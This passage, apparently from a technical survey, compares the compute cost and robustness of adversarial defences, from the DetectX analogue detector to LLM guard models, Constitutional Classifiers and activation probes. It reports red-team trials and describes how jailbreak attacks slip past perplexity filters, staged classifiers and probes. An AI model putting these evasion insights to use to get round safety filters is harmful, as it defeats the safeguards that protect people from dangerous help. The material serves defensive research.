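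Varying the route also makes testing harder. *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined networks that can give their answer after different layers. Earlier tests had often attacked a fixed set of these exits, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. A stricter method lowered measured robustness by 13.52% under AutoAttack. Tests of layer routing could have the same weakness if the attack doesn't adapt to the route.

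### DetectX: reading the currents in an analogue chip

*DetectX* (Moitra and Panda, 2021) is designed for analogue crossbars and needs neither repeated passes nor inexact arithmetic in the rest of the network. A crossbar is a grid of tiny components that each store a weight as an electrical conductance. The chip applies the input values as voltages to the rows, and each component passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance. The currents in a column add up, so each column performs all the multiply-accumulate operations for one output at once.

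The detector adds up the absolute values of the column currents in the first layer:

S = Σ_j |I_j|

Adversarial images tend to give a slightly higher sum, but in an ordinary network the difference is too small to be useful. Moitra and Panda therefore retrain the network in two phases. The first pulls the sums for harmless and adversarial images towards different target values. The second freezes the first layer and uses adversarial training on the rest to restore accuracy.

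A small table then gives the probability that an image with a given sum is harmless. The chip accepts the image if a random number is lower than this probability. An adversarial image assigned a 20% probability of being harmless therefore gets through one time in five, and the attacker can try again, as with diffusion purification. A fixed cutoff would avoid this.

DetectX adds 2.7 nanojoules for a 32×32 image. Scaled to ResNet-50's first layer, that would be about 16 nanojoules, while a whole pass takes 4 millijoules at one picojoule per MAC. The result is ready after the first layer, which is only 3% of ResNet-50's arithmetic, so the chip could stop early. A digital accelerator could calculate the same sum with 0.8 million additions, so the principle doesn't depend on analogue hardware.

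Moitra and Panda report AUCs above 0.95 against strong attacks and say that the detector also withstands attacks designed to evade it. But the sum has a simple gradient, so an attacker can easily include it in the objective, and independent tests would be useful. Variation between analogue components also reduced detection in a preliminary test, and the main experiments assume no such variation.

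## Filters for language models: guard models and probes on activations

A large language model (LLM) reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers train LLMs to refuse requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making chemical weapons, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. The limits placed on changes to images, such as 8/255 per pixel, have no equivalent for jailbreaks, because an attacker can't change a token by a small amount and the new prompt need not resemble any original. The damage comes from a long answer instead of a single wrong label, so a defence can still interrupt the answer while the model is writing it.

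Commercial LLMs run in data centres and don't have to meet a 33-millisecond deadline for each video frame. Their operators care mainly about the average computing cost over millions of conversations and how many harmless requests the defence blocks.

### Text rules, rewriting and perplexity

A list of forbidden words is the simplest non-DNN defence. Searching a prompt for them takes almost no time, but an attacker can choose other words, and chemistry students use many of the forbidden ones in harmless prompts. Fixed rewriting rules, such as replacing unusual characters with ordinary ones, are just as fast. Paraphrasing the whole prompt is closer to purification, but it is a DNN-based defence because a second LLM has to rewrite the prompt token by token.

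The perplexity filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) looks like simple statistics. It rejects a prompt if its tokens are too improbable on average:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}))

T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Suppose a prompt has 980 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1/10 each and 20 consecutive meaningless tokens with a probability of 1/10,000 each. The perplexity of the whole prompt is 11.5, only slightly above the 10 of ordinary text. A windowed filter averages over ten tokens at a time, so it finds a stretch with a perplexity of 10,000.

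Computing these probabilities takes a forward pass of a language model over the whole prompt. A separate model with a tenth of the protected model's weights would add about 10% to the computation needed to read the prompt. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that the filter may need no extra computation, because the protected model produces the probabilities anyway. However, serving software often calculates them only after the last token of a prompt. With 4,096 activations and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, calculating them after every token takes about 1 billion MACs per token, or 4% of a pass through a model with 27 billion weights.

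The perplexity filter worked very well on Gemini against an attack that produces unreadable text, but poorly against one that produces readable text. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity and cause false alarms. In the 2023 tests, attacks that were also optimised for low perplexity almost always passed the plain filter, and 20% of them passed the windowed one.

### Why a guard model is cheap beside a large model

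A guard model is a separate language model that checks prompts or answers, so it belongs to the DNN-based family. A language model needs roughly one MAC per weight for each token. A guard with 8 billion weights needs 160 trillion MACs to process 20,000 tokens, about as many as DiffPure needs to purify one photograph. That is 39,000 times as many as ResNet-50 needs to classify one image, but only 2% of what an LLM with 400 billion weights needs for the same tokens. A ResNet-18 detector adds 44% to the MACs of a ResNet-50 classifier.

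The guard can be much smaller than the LLM because recognising a dangerous request is usually easier than answering it. But the proportion of compute it adds depends on how many weights the LLM uses per token. Reflection AI's model Beam uses 23 billion of its 501 billion weights for each token, so the same guard would add 35% to its compute.

Guards that reason before deciding use more compute. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some launches, which makes the total 1.19 times what it would be without that reasoning. For subjects such as biology, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers and sends only relevant content to the reasoning model. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion weights, fits on a GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*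 reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains such classifiers on synthetic data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and have LLMs write examples of both, including disguised and translated versions. They then fine-tune an input classifier, which reads the whole prompt, and an output classifier, which scores the answer after every token and stops it once the score exceeds a threshold. The output classifier reuses its intermediate results, so it needs only one more step for each new token. In a test with 10,000 attack outputs, harmful information got out before the classifier stopped the answer in 1.17% of cases.

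The published overhead is 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues derived it from token prices and a sample of real conversations, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. At the list prices of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the protected model, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The classifiers, based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, only read, at $0.80 per million tokens:

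(19,930 × 0.80) / (19,323 × 3 + 607 × 15) = 23.8%

This nearly matches the published figure, which is therefore a ratio of prices and may differ from the ratio of MACs.

The input classifier accounts for 97% of this computation because prompts are much longer than answers. In a separate comparison on attack prompts, an input classifier alone reduced the attack success rate from 14% to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier thus stopped three quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded against the input classifier alone, with about 3% of the classifiers' computation.

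Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype with 183 active participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. No participant got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial service. The researchers tested the version with the 23.7% overhead on automatically generated attacks. It blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone, and raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

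Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a later public trial in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours over a week attacking a deployable system. In the last two days, four of them got past the system on all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

### The expected cost of two stages

Further attacks succeeded by making the question and the answer each look harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. This more than halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but increased the computation the defence needs by 50%.

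To bring the cost down, they put a cheaper classifier in front. It examines every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the expensive classifier, which makes the final decision. If the cheap stage costs c₁, the expensive one c₂, and the share passed on is p, the expected cost per exchange is

(1 − p)·c₁ + p·(c₁ + c₂) = c₁ + p·c₂.

In their system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With c₂ = 1 for the second classifier, the expected compute is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, less than half of what running the second classifier on everything would require. The first stage accounts for 77% of the total, so it is the better place to look for further savings.

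Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give illustrative costs for detectors of several sizes, relative to the protected model. With an expensive stage at 25%, the formula gives:

| Cheap stage | c₁ | p | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 25% |
| Small model | 9% | 10% | 11.5% |
| Very small model | 0.6% | 10% | 3.1% |
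| Linear probe | 0.1% | 10% | 2.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.1% | 5.5% | 1.5% |

When c₁ is tiny, total compute depends almost entirely on p. A less accurate first stage has to pass on more traffic to catch the same attacks, so the smallest model doesn't always use the least compute overall.

The first stage also limits the protection, because the second never examines an attack that the first fails to flag. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second recognises 95% of those, the system catches 93%. Attackers can also trigger the second stage on purpose, much as they might force extra passes in DNNShield, but no exchange takes more compute than c₁ + c₂.

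### Linear probes

A linear probe makes the cheap stage almost free by reusing activations that the protected model has already computed. For each token, it calculates

s_t = σ(w · h_t + b),

where h_t contains the activations, w and b come from training, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. This is logistic regression, a classical method, so the probe is a hybrid defence like Ptolemy's random forest. Reading 4,096 activations from each of 46 layers takes 188,000 MACs per token. A separate model with 4 billion weights would need about 21,000 times as many.

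Single tokens often score high by accident, so Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use a running average of the scores that gives half its weight to the newest token. If the average is 0.1 and the next token scores 0.9, the average rises to 0.5. Two more such tokens raise it to 0.7 and then 0.8, so it crosses a threshold of 0.75 only at the third token.

In the production version of Constitutional Classifiers++, a probe passes 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both results, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. With c₁ near zero, the expected cost is 0.055·c₂, an eighth of the 0.43·c₂ for the earlier pair. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report the same eightfold saving, and compare four systems:

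| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the 100% baseline is the original overhead of 23.7%, then 3.5% of that is an overhead of 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an overhead of roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher if the protected model needed less compute.

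The reduction in computational cost is much better established than the gain in robustness. At the discovery rate of the two-classifier system, testers would find an average of 1.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries. If discoveries were independent, they would find one or none almost half the time in a system no more robust than the two-classifier system. The protected models and the rules of the bounty programme also changed between tests.

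Refusals are rare in all four systems. A rate of 0.05% is 500 refusals per million exchanges, about a hundredth of the false alarm rate of many image detectors. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but that earlier figure was 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and was not statistically significant. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the rebuilt older system in the table.

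### Probes in other services

Google also uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as an LLM classifier and is nearly as accurate, with a weighted error of 2.6% compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting the probe flag or pass the clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to the LLM gave a lower error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

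A probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long texts, because a few suspicious tokens hardly affected the average. A probe that used the highest average in any ten-token window missed 3%. But when an LLM rewrote the attacks to disguise them, this second probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

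A probe that adds very little arithmetic can still slow a language model noticeably. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam with about 350,000 weights. It contains a small recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier tokens, so it is closer to the DNN-based family. The probe adds less than 0.002% to Beam's arithmetic, but when it shared Beam's four GPUs, throughput with 64 users fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The server holds back each token until the probe has scored it. Running the probe on a fifth GPU reduced the throughput loss to 0.6%, but throughput per GPU was then about 20% lower than without the probe.

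With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in long sessions, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose LLM that read the text, detected 72.7%. The probe had the advantage of training on about a million labelled passages. It flagged 0.56% of ordinary programming sessions, compared with 0.03% for Kimi K3. In a replay of recorded jailbreaks, the probe reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had received no feedback from it and so could not adapt.

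### Tests by government institutes

Government researchers have also broken Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the American and British AI testing institutes found universal jailbreaks tailored to its defences, and that Anthropic used them to improve its filters. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that safeguards had improved but that every system it tested remained vulnerable, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Two months later, the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The number of hours a defence withstands manual testing is therefore a poor guide to how long it would withstand such a tool.

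However, the operator of a commercial service can investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and can retrain the classifiers when someone finds a gap. Anthropic deliberately left its classifiers unchanged during the public trial, so the trial did not measure how much retraining would help.
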